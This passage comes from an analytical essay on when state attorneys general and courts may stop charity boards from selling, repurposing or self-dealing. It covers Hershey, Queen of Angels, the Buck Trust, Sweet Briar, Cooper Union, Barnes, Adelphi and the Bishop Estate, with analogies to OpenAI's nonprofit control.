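Pellegrini also thought Fisher had gone to court too early, because nobody could know whether a deal would do any harm until the trustees had negotiated one. Wrigley's promise about the factories gives this argument some support, since a judge could have weighed it against Zimmerman's prediction. But experts on both sides had testified that the trustees would complete a sale soon after the final bids, perhaps within days. An attorney general who waits for a signed contract also faces a buyer with rights under it. The court could have met both concerns by letting the trustees sign a contract that depended on its approval. Fisher's original petition had asked for a condition of that kind.

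Some evidence suggests that Milton Hershey cared about the town as well as the school. His deed placed the school in Derry Township, where the town stands, and gave preference to children from three nearby counties. He kept control of the company in the trust until he died in 1945. J. Bruce McKinney, a former pupil who spent 14 years on the trust's board, said Hershey had planned the school, the town and the company to be "all woven together" (Zehr 2002, *Hershey School Part of Fight Over Candy Giant*).

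Klick and Sitkoff find this unconvincing. They argue that a preference for local orphans is just as consistent with a founder who put orphans first and expected the school to take children from further away when it had room. Morgan had also pointed to two other charities that Hershey set up for the township's residents and schools. These show his concern for the town, but also that he knew how to provide for it directly when he wanted to. Larkin adds that Hershey considered selling the company more than once.

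The American Law Institute used a thinly disguised version of the case in a 2007 draft. Under the draft, the school's board may sell, because keeping the company for the town's benefit is not one of the school's charitable purposes. Pennsylvania's legislature had already taken the opposite approach in November 2002, when it directed trustees of charitable trusts to consider a major local business's economic effect on the community when making investment decisions. A trustee who wants to sell a controlling stake that came from the founder must first notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustee must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and prevent a significant loss to the trust, or to avoid impairing its charitable purpose.

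Charity law scholar Marion Fremont-Smith, quoted by Klick and Sitkoff, called the statute an unusual interference with trustees and "a perversion of the intent of many donors". Fisher's position became law in Pennsylvania only because legislators enacted it. Under ordinary trust law, the trustees probably had the better argument about the town, though they might still have lost on whether the sale was reasonable for the school.

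### What the share price showed

Klick and Sitkoff tried to measure what it cost to block the sale. They used an event study, which separates the effect of a piece of news on a share price from the general movement of the market. They began with the 100 trading days before the news broke and estimated how Hershey's daily return had varied with the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

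expected Hershey return = a + b × S&P 500 return

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting a line to those 100 days. For each later day, Klick and Sitkoff put the market's return into the formula and subtracted the result from Hershey's actual return. The difference is the "abnormal" return, the part that the market's movement does not explain.

| Date in 2002 | News | Previous close | Close | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
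|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Plan to sell becomes public | $62.50 | $78.30 | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
| 4 September | Injunction | $75.60 | $72.51 | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | First trading day after trustees reject bids | $73.81 | $65.00 | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

*Klick and Sitkoff's figures; small differences are due to rounding.*

Before the announcement, Hershey's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The July jump was 21 times that size and the fall after the trustees gave up was almost ten times, so either is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the injunction's effect is weaker. When Klick and Sitkoff compared it with 600 randomly chosen days in Hershey's history, it was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. Three other food and chocolate companies also rose unusually on 25 July, which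 suggests that something else helped the sector that day. Allowing for them cut Hershey's abnormal gain to 22.6%.

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the loss in dollars by multiplying 25.5% by the company's market value of $10.7 billion on 25 July. They got a loss to all shareholders of about $2.7 billion, with a range of $2.4 billion to $3 billion. The trust's 32% share came to roughly $850 million, or 15% of its assets. Both estimates are too high because $10.7 billion is the company's value after the jump, and the shares rose by 25.5% of their lower price the day before. With the same number of shares, the gain was about $2.2 billion. The trust's part was about $700 million, which is still a very large sum for a charity to give up.

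Klick and Sitkoff blame the trustees as well as Fisher. With 77% of the votes, the trustees could already have made the company's managers run it more profitably. If they had, news that they were giving up control should not have raised the share price. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge other explanations for the rise. The trustees may have preferred safe dividends to risky growth, or investors may have expected a buyer to overpay for the sake of becoming larger. Klick and Sitkoff reply that in each case the trustees could have sold and taken the money for the school.

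That is persuasive about the trust's wealth, but it does not show that the injunction harmed the children, because the school was already rich. Klick and Sitkoff say that another $850 million would not have changed its ability to pay for its daily operations. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, although the trust had grown enormously. The benefit of more money to children depended on whether the trustees would have admitted more of them or opened another school, which cannot be predicted from a share price. The share price also leaves out the benefit of diversifying, which would have made the trust safer after a sale even if it had gained nothing on the price.

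A share price also leaves out what a sale takes from people other than shareholders. If investors expected a buyer to make money by closing plants, part of the shareholders' gain would have come from the workers. Klick and Sitkoff answer that $850 million was about $62,000 for each of the company's employees, so the trust could have sold, paid the whole gain to the community and still ended up with safer investments. That would have been hard to do lawfully, because the trust's money was for the school. But the calculation shows that keeping the shares was an expensive way to protect jobs.

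Blocking the sale did not protect jobs for long. In early 2007 Hershey said it would cut 1,500 jobs, 12% of its workforce, and open a factory in Mexico. Nobody knows how many jobs Wrigley would have cut if it had bought Hershey, or whether it would have kept its promise. Later that year the trust's chairman complained that Hershey's shares had grown at half the rate of the S&P 500 since January 2002.

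A rising share price could be even more misleading in OpenAI's case. In *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, the anthropologist Peter Kurie notes that the OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of the company and, like the Hershey trust, controls it through special rights. The Hershey trust owns a chocolate company to pay for a school, which another investment could also fund. OpenAI's charitable purpose concerns the effects of the company's technology, so controlling the company is one of the main ways to pursue it. If OpenAI's shares rose on news that the foundation was giving up control, the reason might be that investors expected the company to be less bound by its mission. An event study would count the rise as a gain, even though the charity had lost the means to carry out its purpose.

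### The board after 2002

Blocking the sale kept the company under the trust's control but did not fix how the trust was run. Fisher's 2002 reform agreement barred trustees from also sitting on the boards of companies the trust controlled, but the state largely undid the agreement a year later. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general who had advised opponents of the sale, later chaired the trust's board. He sat on three paid Hershey boards and earned about $500,000 a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey Trust probe* (2013).

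In 2006 the trust bought a loss-making golf course for $12 million, two to three times its own appraisal of the course's value. It then spent $5 million on a clubhouse with a bar and restaurant. The school said that it needed the land as a buffer around new student homes and that local land prices were soaring. Morgan had criticised the 2002 board as "distant and disconnected" from the charity, and four local people had joined the board to help fix this. The danger in the golf course deal was that the board was too close to local people, because the sellers were business executives, doctors and lawyers from the Hershey area.

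The state investigated for more than two years. In May 2013 Attorney General Kathleen Kane announced a settlement and said she had not found that the board breached its duties. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* reports that she imposed no penalties. The settlement set board members' pay at $30,000 a year plus $4,500 for each long meeting, and required them to fly coach. It barred anyone from sitting on all three paid boards. The trust also had to give the attorney general a month's notice of property deals above $250,000 and use its "best efforts" to recruit experts on children at risk.

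Less than three years later, Kane's office suspected that the board was breaking these terms. Associated Press (2016) reported that in February 2016 the office had asked for three members to resign. Board members had spent more than $4 million of the charity's money since mid-2015 on law firms to investigate one another. One firm charged $650,000 for an investigation that cleared a member of breaking the conflict-of-interest policy after one of the trust's money managers gave the member's son a summer internship.

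The state reached a second settlement with the charity in July 2016, its fourth attempt to fix the charity since 1994 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Critics assail Kane's latest attempt to reform the Hershey School board* (2016). The settlement required five of the nine board members to leave by the end of 2017, limited members to ten years with a possible one-year extension, and set their pay at $110,000. The board also had to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before appointing anyone new. Members could no longer charge the trust for first-class flights, spa treatments or their families' travel (Daily Herald, 2016).

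Kane did not make the members repay the legal fees, which she regarded as the cost of a "legitimate dispute". Joseph Berning, a former pupil who had campaigned for reform since the 1990s, said this left the board free to spend the trust's money however it liked, as long as its members agreed. Kane could not sign the settlement herself. She was awaiting a criminal trial over leaked grand jury information, and the state had suspended her law licence.

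In June 2016, while the trust's board was under investigation, another buyer, the food company Mondelez, offered $107 a share for Hershey, or about $23 billion. Hershey's directors refused. *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption* (DuVall, 2016) put the trust's voting power at 81%, so no buyer could succeed without the trust's support. The settlement did not change the trust's right to vote its stock (FOX43, *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company*, 2016). In late 2025 Kurie put the trust's stake at about 28% of the shares and 80% of the votes.

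An injunction suited the sale because it was a single event that a judge could stop. The later problems came from how the trustees chose, paid and supervised one another, and the state mostly dealt with these problems by getting the same board to accept new rules. The trust had already promised in 1994 to limit members to two five-year terms, but when Kane announced the same limit in 2016, the board's chairwoman, Velma Redmond, had served for 13 years. Kane let her stay until the end of 2017 for continuity.

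## Stopping a board from changing or ending its charity's work

The Hershey trustees wanted to sell a company but never proposed to stop running their school. Other boards have tried to keep a charity's assets but use them for a different purpose, or to close the charity. To settle such a dispute, a judge has to decide what the charity's purpose is and whether the board's plan would abandon it. Checking that the directors were careful and honest is not enough, because honest directors can still spend money meant for one purpose on another.

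### A hospital that wanted to run clinics

Queen of Angels, a nonprofit hospital in Los Angeles, opened in 1927 with Franciscan nuns on its staff. It later ran into financial difficulty, and in April 1971 its directors approved leasing the hospital to W.D.C. Services, a commercial operator, for 25 years, with options for another 20. The rent would be at least $800,000 a year for two years and $1 million a year after that. The directors planned to spend much of it on free clinics for poor people in east and south central Los Angeles. California's attorney general, Evelle Younger, disputed the plan, so the hospital asked a court to declare the lease valid, and the trial judge did.

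The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 1977, in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*. The hospital had argued that the purposes listed in its articles of incorporation, including medical treatment and "acts of Christian charity", were broad enough to cover clinics. Presiding Justice Kaus agreed, and he was willing to assume that the clinics were a worthy use of the money. But he held that while the hospital could add clinics and pay for them out of its income, it could not "cease to perform the primary purpose for which it was organized".

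Kaus looked first at the articles of incorporation to identify that primary purpose. The corporation's name described a hospital, the listed purposes all presupposed one, and clinics were not mentioned. He then looked at the charity's conduct. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, told the tax authorities that it was in the "business of running a hospital", and asked the public for donations on that basis.

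The articles named four successors, one after another, to receive the assets if the charity gave up its work. Kaus concluded that the directors could keep the assets only if they kept running a hospital, and that the assets would go to a successor if they abandoned it. He treated *Holt*, the case of the osteopathic college, as controlling.

Kaus also rejected an agreement under which the hospital would pay $200 a month to every nun in the order over 70, including those who had never worked at the hospital. The order had claimed $16 million for the sisters' past services, and the hospital's directors had accepted the claim. The trial judge found that the order had made the claim honestly but that it had no basis. Younger therefore won on both main issues without having to prove bad faith.

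The test is easiest to apply when a charity's founding document names an activity. If the articles had committed Queen of Angels to caring for the sick poor of Los Angeles, the directors would probably have won. OpenAI's purpose of benefiting all of humanity is a result rather than an activity, so a board could argue that almost any use of the assets serves it. A court could try to narrow the purpose by looking at OpenAI's history and its statements to donors and tax officials. But Kaus thought the hospital's articles were enough by themselves and used other evidence only to confirm his reading, so his opinion does not show how far a charity's conduct can narrow a broadly worded purpose.

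The hospital stayed in its old building for another twelve years. According to UNLV's *Nonprofit and Public Entities*, it merged with Hollywood Presbyterian in 1985, and the old site closed in 1989. Tenet, a for-profit chain, later bought the merged hospital. California Healthline's *Commitment To Charity Smooths Queen Of Angels Purchase* reported that the net proceeds would fund a new nonprofit foundation for health care in the Greater Hollywood area. A pastor bought the empty building in 1996 and turned it into a shelter and social services centre for poor and homeless people, which is closer to what the directors wanted in 1971 than to what the court required.

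### Selling a hospital to pay for different work

Younger and the hospital's directors argued over a lease that the directors had already approved. In New York in 1999, by contrast, a charity that wanted to sell nearly everything it owned had to get a court's permission first. Fried (1999) explained in *Manhattan Eye, Ear v. Spitzer* that the judge had to be satisfied that the price and terms were "fair and reasonable" and that the sale would promote the charity's purposes.

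The Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital was a respected specialist hospital that also taught and did research. Its board decided to close it, sell the property to a cancer hospital and a developer, and use the proceeds for diagnostic and treatment centres in poorer parts of the city. The board argued that this was still health care, and that the new centres would reach people who needed it more. But Quimbee's *Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* lists the corporation's main purposes as running a hospital and a postgraduate medical school. The attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, opposed the sale. The hospital's surgeon directors, a health workers' union and two other hospital groups joined the case.

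Judge Fried refused permission on both grounds, according to Lexplug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*. The sale would have abandoned the hospital's historic mission, and the price did not include its value as a going concern, meaning a working hospital with staff, patients and a reputation. The two failings were connected, because a buyer that wants a building has no reason to pay for the surgical teams inside it. A board that has already given up on the hospital will therefore tend to get a price for the real estate alone. The price can then be evidence of whether the board kept to the charity's purpose, as well as of how carefully it acted.

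Because the statute required permission, the hospital had to show that its plan met the test, and Spitzer did not need to prove that the directors had breached a duty. The hospital never carried out the sale. It became part of Lenox Hill Hospital, one of the groups that had joined the case, and it keeps its name within Northwell Health, which now includes Lenox Hill.

### Money that would do more good elsewhere

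Beryl Buck lived in Marin County, north of San Francisco. Her will left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable purposes "in that county". She died in 1975, and the estate valued her shares in Belridge Oil at about $12 million for tax purposes. In 1979 Shell bought them for $253 million. Marin was then among the richest counties in the United States. The charity that distributed the money, the San Francisco Foundation, also served four other counties with far more poverty.

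The foundation had two ways to change the restriction, as the law professor Harvey Dale explains in *The Buck Trust* (1987). Its own rules included a "variance power" to alter a donor's instructions without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984 the committee voted four to two in favour, with one abstention, so the foundation had to ask a court to change the restriction under cy pres. It wanted to spend an unspecified part of the income in the other four counties.

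The foundation argued that keeping all the money in Marin was "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient", given the size of the fund and the greater needs nearby. It did not claim that Marin had run out of needs, and its own records would have contradicted that. A year before the petition, its director, Martin Paley, had written that good applications from Marin exceeded the income available and would do so for at least five years. A consultant the foundation hired in 1983 concluded that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs. In a 1979 legal memo, the foundation's lawyers had also been warned that no American court had yet applied cy pres as liberally as the petition would require.

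John Simon, a Yale law professor who advised the foundation, made a better argument about what Buck herself would have wanted. He argued that most foundations match the area they serve to the money they have, and that Buck had chosen one county for what she thought was a much smaller gift. If she had known the fortune would be twenty times as large, she might have shared it with Marin's neighbours. But its size may not have surprised her so much. Her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, said that she and her husband thought the oil shares were worth far more than their trading price and told him to hold on to them. The judge, Homer Thompson, found that she meant the money for Marin whatever its value.

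Early in the trial, Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties, and newspapers reported that he had destroyed the foundation's case. Dale disagrees, because existing law was already against the foundation and its realistic hope was to persuade a higher court to change that law. The foundation could have put the excluded evidence in writing and appealed. The ruling also follows the same logic as Queen of Angels, where the worth of the new purpose was irrelevant.

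Thompson did allow evidence that grants in Marin were inefficient, but it hurt the foundation's side, which offered it. Foundation staff had to criticise grants that the foundation had publicly praised. The charities that had received those grants were furious, and many joined the effort to remove the foundation as trustee. Paley later told Dale that he would have opposed the lawsuit if he had known it would require such testimony. The foundation's lawyer replied that the witnesses had praised the Marin grants and had said only that the money could do more elsewhere.

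In July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned as trustee. A group of would-be beneficiaries from outside Marin continued to pursue the claim, and Thompson still had to decide it. On 15 August he ruled that cy pres did not apply. Nobody appealed, so the most famous American case on this question produced no ruling that binds another court. The trust paid the lawyers' fees, which came to more than $12 million.

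In 1980 the attorney general's office had raised the possibility that Marin might reach a point of "charitable surplus or saturation", but it opposed the petition at trial. Its staff insisted that its position had been consistent, but Dale reports that most observers saw a reversal. A board that relies on an official's early sympathy may no longer have it by the time of trial.

According to the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*, the new foundation took over the trust in January 1987 and grew into one of the country's largest community foundations. The money stayed in Marin, as Buck's will required, but the people it helped did not have to live there. In 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund*, Thompson heard 21 proposals for major projects that would benefit "all humankind". One result was the Buck Institute, a centre in Marin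 for research on ageing. The San Francisco Foundation could have looked for such projects from the start, without seeking to change the will.

### Closing a college

The San Francisco Foundation had too much money for its purpose, but the board of Sweet Briar College, a women's college in rural Virginia with about 530 students, thought the college had too little. In February 2015 the board voted to close the college that August, citing "insurmountable financial challenges", according to WTVR's *Sweet Briar College to remain open; alumnae make $12 million commitment* (2015). Alumnae formed a group called Saving Sweet Briar and hired a law firm.

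Ellen Bowyer, the attorney for the surrounding county, brought the leading lawsuit in the state's name. ABA Journal's *Stop efforts to close Sweet Briar* reports that she wanted an injunction, an outsider in temporary charge, and a new president and board. Bowyer argued that Sweet Briar was a trust, so its directors needed a court's approval to end its work. The college replied that it was a corporation making a business decision, according to The EDU Ledger's *Virginia Attorney General Announces Rescue Plan for Sweet Briar College*. On 9 June Virginia's Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial judge, holding that trust law can apply to a corporation.

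By then Virginia's attorney general, Mark Herring, had brought all sides into mediation. He had been slow to side with the critics. In May, Nonprofit Quarterly's *AG Herring versus the Sweet Briar Stakeholders* (2015) suggested that he might not have understood how many people the closure would harm or that it might violate donors' terms. He announced a deal on 20 June, and Judge James Updike approved it two days later, as The Bond Buyer's *Deal Approved to Keep Sweet Briar College Open* reported.

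The parties' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2015) provided for new funding and new leadership. Saving Sweet Briar promised $12 million in donations for the coming academic year, with the first $2.5 million due within two weeks. Herring agreed to release restrictions on $16 million of the endowment so the college could use it for running costs. At least 13 directors would resign, and the board would elect at least 18 new ones from a list drawn up by the people who had sued. The president would also leave, and Phillip Stone was expected to replace him.

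No judge found that the old directors had breached a duty, and their fears about money had some basis. Their opponents had to raise $12 million in donations and use restricted endowment money to pay for a single year. But the college was still enrolling students a decade later, so its difficulties were not insurmountable. The directors might fairly answer that the donations arrived only because they had announced the closure, but that is also a reason to warn donors publicly before voting to close.

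The deal gave the critics, who believed the college could survive, a majority on the board and made them find much of the money, so a judge didn't have to decide whether it could survive. Giving them a majority was a much more drastic remedy than the changes Fisher negotiated at Hershey. But unlike the Hershey critics, they had their judgment put to the test, because the new board would have had to close the college itself if the money had run out.

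### Cooper Union and its monitor

Cooper Union, a college of art, architecture and engineering in New York City, had long given every student a full-tuition scholarship. In 2013 its trustees voted to charge tuition to students entering from 2014. A group of professors, students and alumni sued, arguing that the deed and charter of Peter Cooper, who founded the college in 1859, prohibited tuition. The trustees replied that the group had no standing to sue and was wrong about the law.

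New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, investigated. Higher Ed Dive reports that his office traced the trouble to a 2006 plan for a new engineering building, which the college financed with a $175 million loan based on "optimistic assumptions". But in March 2025 the college's interim president, Malcolm King, told the board that the need for tuition had developed over decades of structural deficits, according to minutes published by Cooper Union.

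The parties agreed a settlement in September 2015, and a judge approved it that December, calling it "a proper solution", according to Cooper Union's *Judge Approves Consent Decree* (2015). Schneiderman asked the court to interpret Cooper's deed and charter, under cy pres, as allowing tuition. In return, the trustees promised to work in good faith towards making the college free again without lowering its academic quality or shrinking its enrolment.

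The New York Supreme Court's *Consent Decree* (2015) changed who would examine whether the college could afford free tuition. It did not order free tuition, because the parties agreed that nobody could yet tell whether it was affordable. Anyone who had been a trustee in October 2006 had to leave by December 2016. Two students joined the board as voting members, and an alumni trustee would always be its chair or vice chair. A new Free Education Committee, with two-thirds of its seats reserved for alumni and student trustees, had until January 2018 to propose a plan. The full board then had to vote on the plan and, if it adopted it, carry it out.

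Schneiderman also got to choose an outside financial monitor. The monitor had no vote and could not block anything, but it attended every board meeting, including closed sessions, and could demand any document. Before the board voted on an important financial proposal, the monitor had to give its recommendation and reasons, and the minutes recorded them. Each year it reported to the board and the attorney general on the college's finances, on any unbudgeted spending above $100,000, and on whether the trustees had acted in good faith. The college had to post the reports on its website, with confidential material removed.

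A trustee could still reject the monitor's advice, but only on the record and under the attorney general's oversight. If the attorney general thought the college was breaking the agreement, he could return to the same judge without starting a new lawsuit. The original plaintiffs could not, because they had given up their claims and only the attorney general could enforce the settlement against the college. The decree also protected the trustees, who would be presumed to be complying with Cooper's deed if they followed it.

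The state's agreements with the Hershey trustees mostly relied on the trustees to report their own conduct. An independent monitor inside the boardroom is an obvious improvement, but Cooper Union's trustees had accepted theirs, and a New York judge later refused to impose one on the National Rifle Association. Cooper Union's main question was also one that outside accountants know how to examine: whether the college could balance its books and still stop charging tuition. A monitor at an AI lab would have to judge decisions about safety, which have no agreed equivalent of financial accounts to check.

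The attorney general appointed Kroll, an investigations and consulting firm, in July 2016, more than seven months after the decree's deadline. In March 2018 the board adopted a ten-year plan to restore full scholarships for all undergraduates, paid for by cuts and fundraising. According to Cooper Union's *Cooper Board Approves Plan to Return to Full-Tuition Scholarships*, the board softened the committee's version by postponing reductions in graduate scholarships. Kroll called the plan "responsible and aggressive". The president, Laura Sparks, told reporters that it had "built-in guardrails" that would let the college slow down if it missed its financial targets (Associated Press, 2018).

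Cooper Union has partly restored free tuition. During the pandemic it kept increasing scholarships, and the average student had 78% of tuition covered, according to Artnet News' *The Cooper Union Says It Is on Track to Restore Tuition-Free Education*. In September 2024 the college announced free tuition for its next four classes of seniors, and it later added the Class of 2029. Every student now gets at least half of tuition covered, and nearly 60% paid no tuition in 2024–25, according to Cooper Union.

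The decree and Kroll's appointment ended on 31 December 2024, so the trustees have had to carry out the remaining several years of the plan without a monitor. According to Cooper Union's minutes, the board heard in June 2025 that the college was meeting three of its four financial guardrails but was behind on the most important one, its net surplus, because its real estate was earning less than planned. Fundraising was also behind the previous year's pace. Under the donors' commitment, the students who graduate in 2027 are spending their final year tuition-free. The target for everyone else is still the 2028–29 academic year.

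### Moving the Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes created a foundation in 1922 to teach people to understand art. He hung one of the world's great private collections of modern paintings in a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, and ordered that after his death the pictures should stay exactly where they were. By 2002 the foundation was nearly out of money, and its trustees asked a court to let them move the collection to the centre of Philadelphia and expand the board from five members to fifteen. Three large foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the court agreed.

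Mike Fisher, the attorney general who had taken the Hershey trustees to court that same year, supported the change. Some of the foundation's students opposed it, but the judge, Stanley Ott, gave them only a limited role in the case. In January 2004 Ott criticised the attorney general's office for backing the trustees before the hearings and failing to test whether there were alternatives, though it was the only participant with both the authority and the duty to do so. He called for more evidence about the foundation's finances, including whether it could save itself by selling land or art not on display in the gallery.

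Ott approved the move in December 2004. He found that the foundation could not raise enough by selling those other assets, and that its location was an administrative detail he could change to save its educational purpose. The new gallery opened in 2012 and reproduces the old rooms and Barnes's arrangement of the pictures.

### Where judges drew the line

The Buck and Barnes trustees both wanted to escape a restriction on place, but only the Barnes trustees succeeded. One reason is that Buck's instruction determined which community would benefit, so sending money elsewhere would have changed the gift's purpose, whereas the Barnes gallery could teach the same subject with the same paintings a few miles away. Lawyers call a change like the Barnes move "deviation", meaning that a court alters a charity's operating terms to protect its purpose.

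The distinction is not clear-cut. Barnes gave detailed orders about his gallery because he thought the setting was part of the teaching, and his supporters saw the move as a betrayal. A judge who calls a term administrative has largely decided to allow the change. The Barnes trustees' shortage of money probably mattered more than how the terms were classified. The Buck trustees had plenty of money and could only say that they would prefer to spend it differently.

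But lack of money does not excuse every change. Queen of Angels was also in difficulty, and Kaus still would not let it give up running a hospital. Cooper Union's trustees got permission to charge tuition, but the school went on teaching the same subjects and the trustees had to keep trying to make it free again. A board in financial trouble can therefore expect some freedom to change how it pursues its charity's purpose. If it wants a new purpose, it must meet the cy pres test or let another charity take the assets.

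Judges should also ask where the pressure on a charity comes from. The Barnes Foundation's deficits were real, but its rescuers chose to help only if it moved its gallery to Philadelphia, and that condition then became part of the argument that the move was necessary. Investors later put similar pressure on OpenAI by tying some of their funding to a restructuring. If a court accepts such conditions without checking whether the charity could find money elsewhere, anyone rich enough to rescue a charity can also decide what happens to its founding terms.

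OpenAI's abandoned plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business most resembles the plan at Queen of Angels. In both cases a charity would have handed its main operation to someone else and used the income for other good works. Under Kaus's reasoning, a court would have had to decide whether building AI safely was the charity's purpose, and whether the charity could still pursue it after giving up control.

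In all six cases, the attorney general's final position prevailed on the main question, whether that meant stopping a change, negotiating one or supporting it. Six well-known disputes are not a fair sample, and attorneys general do lose, as Delaware's did in *Oberly*. But the pattern makes their judgement very important. As the Barnes case shows, when the official who is supposed to test a board's plan has already endorsed it, the judge may have nobody else in court with the power to demand the evidence.

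## Removing trustees and dissolving charities after self-dealing

To settle the Queen of Angels dispute, Judge Kaus had to decide what the hospital was for. A court can usually avoid that question in cases of self-dealing, where a trustee, director or officer uses a position at the charity for personal gain, for instance by having it buy from a company they own. Excessive pay raises the same problem when the recipient has influence over the people who set it.

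Courts accept self-dealing as a ground for state intervention more readily than any other. The business judgment rule protects only honest, disinterested decisions, so it does not cover a director with a personal stake in a deal. The evidence is also familiar to judges, since contracts, invoices, minutes and expense claims show who got the money and who agreed to it. A judge can assess them without deciding how to teach art or run an eye hospital. Brody agrees that enforcers should concentrate on self-dealing, but she warns that officials can define it too broadly and may come to see a board that defies local opinion as disloyal to its charity.

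### Adelphi University

Adelphi, a private university on Long Island, had 19 trustees, including its president, Peter Diamandopoulos. In autumn 1995 the state attorney general's office began looking into his pay. On 29 April 1996 the Committee to Save Adelphi, a group of professors, students and former trustees, filed its own complaint with New York's Board of Regents. The Regents are an administrative body that charters colleges, and by statute they can remove a college's trustees for misconduct, neglect of duty or failure to carry out its educational purposes. Adelphi's critics could therefore bring their complaint directly to the body that could remove the board, whereas Pennsylvania's highest court later ruled that Hershey's alumni lacked standing.

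Three members of the New York State Board of Regents heard 28 witnesses over 27 days. Their report, *Committee to Save Adelphi v. Diamandopoulos*, relied heavily on the university's own records. Diamandopoulos's salary rose from $95,000 in 1985 to $330,750 in 1995, while undergraduate enrolment fell by 44%. With housing, deferred pay and other benefits, he cost Adelphi about $837,000 in 1995–96. Before the complaint, the full board had voted on his package only once, in March 1994. His lawyer had drafted the contracts, no lawyer had reviewed them for Adelphi, and the board voted without seeing copies. According to the minutes, he was in the room and did not recuse himself.

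One of the contracts let him buy a Manhattan apartment from the university for $905,000. Adelphi had paid $1.15 million for it ten months earlier and had spent up to $190,000 more on furniture and improvements. A member of the compensation committee testified that the committee had set the price by "shooting arrows in the air".

Two other trustees had sold services to the university. Ernesta Procope, who became the board's chair in 1993, owned an insurance brokerage that at first advised Adelphi for free. It then assessed a rival broker's proposal, advised against it, and later earned about $1.2 million in commissions. George Lois's advertising agency earned about $155,000. The other trustees thought both firms were working for free because Diamandopoulos had told them so.

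The trustees argued that the insurance arrangement was fair to Adelphi, a defence that had worked for the Kirby family in *Oberly*. The panel answered that fairness determines whether a corporation can cancel a contract, but does not clear a trustee who put her own interests first. Procope had also eliminated the competition that might have shown whether Adelphi was getting a good price. In New York, at least, officials may therefore be able to remove a trustee over a deal that a court would leave in place.

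Most of the 19 trustees had made no money from Adelphi. The panel recommended removing them for neglect, because they had approved the president's pay without informing themselves and had done nothing when they learned of their colleagues' contracts. It did not defer to their business judgment, because they had not exercised any. In June 1996, after the complaint, the board voted to approve the pay retroactively, but the panel held that trustees must take care when they make a decision, rather than after an investigation begins.

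The panel did not accept every charge. It cleared a trustee whose law firm had worked for Adelphi, because he had not shared in the fees. It criticised Diamandopoulos for leaving his salary off the university's tax filings for five years, but said it could not remove him for that, because filing was his job as president and the Regents could punish only his conduct as a trustee. It also spared Donald Kagan, who had attended his first board meeting in June 1996.

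Diamandopoulos's supporters said the case wasn't really about self-dealing. He wanted a curriculum built on the Western classics, and he had powerful conservative allies. According to Rosenberg's *The Twilight of Reason*, a history hostile to Diamandopoulos, the university blamed the investigation on a "band of faculty dissidents" and pointed out that the professors had a union. John Silber, a trustee and the president of Boston University, testified that removing the board would be "nothing short of a national calamity".

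The panel mostly stayed out of the dispute at Adelphi over what the university should teach. It did not object, for instance, to the honours college Diamandopoulos had founded. But New York law requires a nonprofit's pay to be "commensurate with services performed", so the panel had to examine enrolment, fundraising and college rankings to judge how well he had done. It admitted that this judgment was partly subjective and might not have justified removal in a milder case. It also recommended removing the trustees on a non-financial ground, that they had shut the faculty out of academic decisions. Even in a strong self-dealing case, officials may end up assessing how well a board has run its institution.

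The Regents voted 14 to 1 to remove 18 of the 19 trustees on 10 February 1997, just over nine months after the complaint. The old trustees won a brief stay, then gave up their seats. The Regents had no power to dismiss Diamandopoulos as president, but the new trustees they had chosen soon did, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Adelphi trustees fire president* (1997) reported.

The attorney general then sued the former trustees for money. Adelphi had paid for their defence before the Regents and, shortly before their removal, had paid a new law firm a $250,000 retainer to represent them. Judge Ramos allowed the state to pursue claims over both payments and refused to make Adelphi advance the cost of defending the new lawsuit. In 1998 the former trustees settled and agreed to pay the university more than $1 million. Pennsylvania was later more lenient with Hershey's trustees over their legal fees.

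### The Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left her land in trust for schools in Hawaii. By the 1990s the Bishop Estate was the state's largest private landowner and worth billions of dollars. Its only beneficiary, the Kamehameha Schools, taught more than 3,000 children of native Hawaiian descent. The justices of Hawaii's supreme court chose the five trustees, who included former leaders of both houses of the legislature. In 1998 each trustee was earning about $840,000 a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Unusual Move, Hawaii Seeks to Remove Trustees of Embattled Bishop Estate*. The trustees said the work was full-time.

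The trouble began at the school, where one trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, interfered so closely that she ordered every kindergartner to learn the trustees' names and faces, as the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006) recounts. On 15 May 1997, thousands of staff, alumni and other Hawaiians marched in protest from the royal mausoleum to the estate's headquarters, according to Hawaii Reporter.

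On 9 August the Star-Bulletin published *Broken Trust* (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997), a 6,400-word essay by four eminent native Hawaiians and a law professor. Two of them had been judges, and another had been principal of Kamehameha. *Broken Trust* objected to how the trustees got their jobs, how much they earned and how they governed. It disputed the common belief that the princess's will had provided for such high pay, and argued that a "web of relationships" between the estate and the judiciary had damaged both. Courts usually oversee charities, but here the state's highest judges had appointed the trustees under suspicion.

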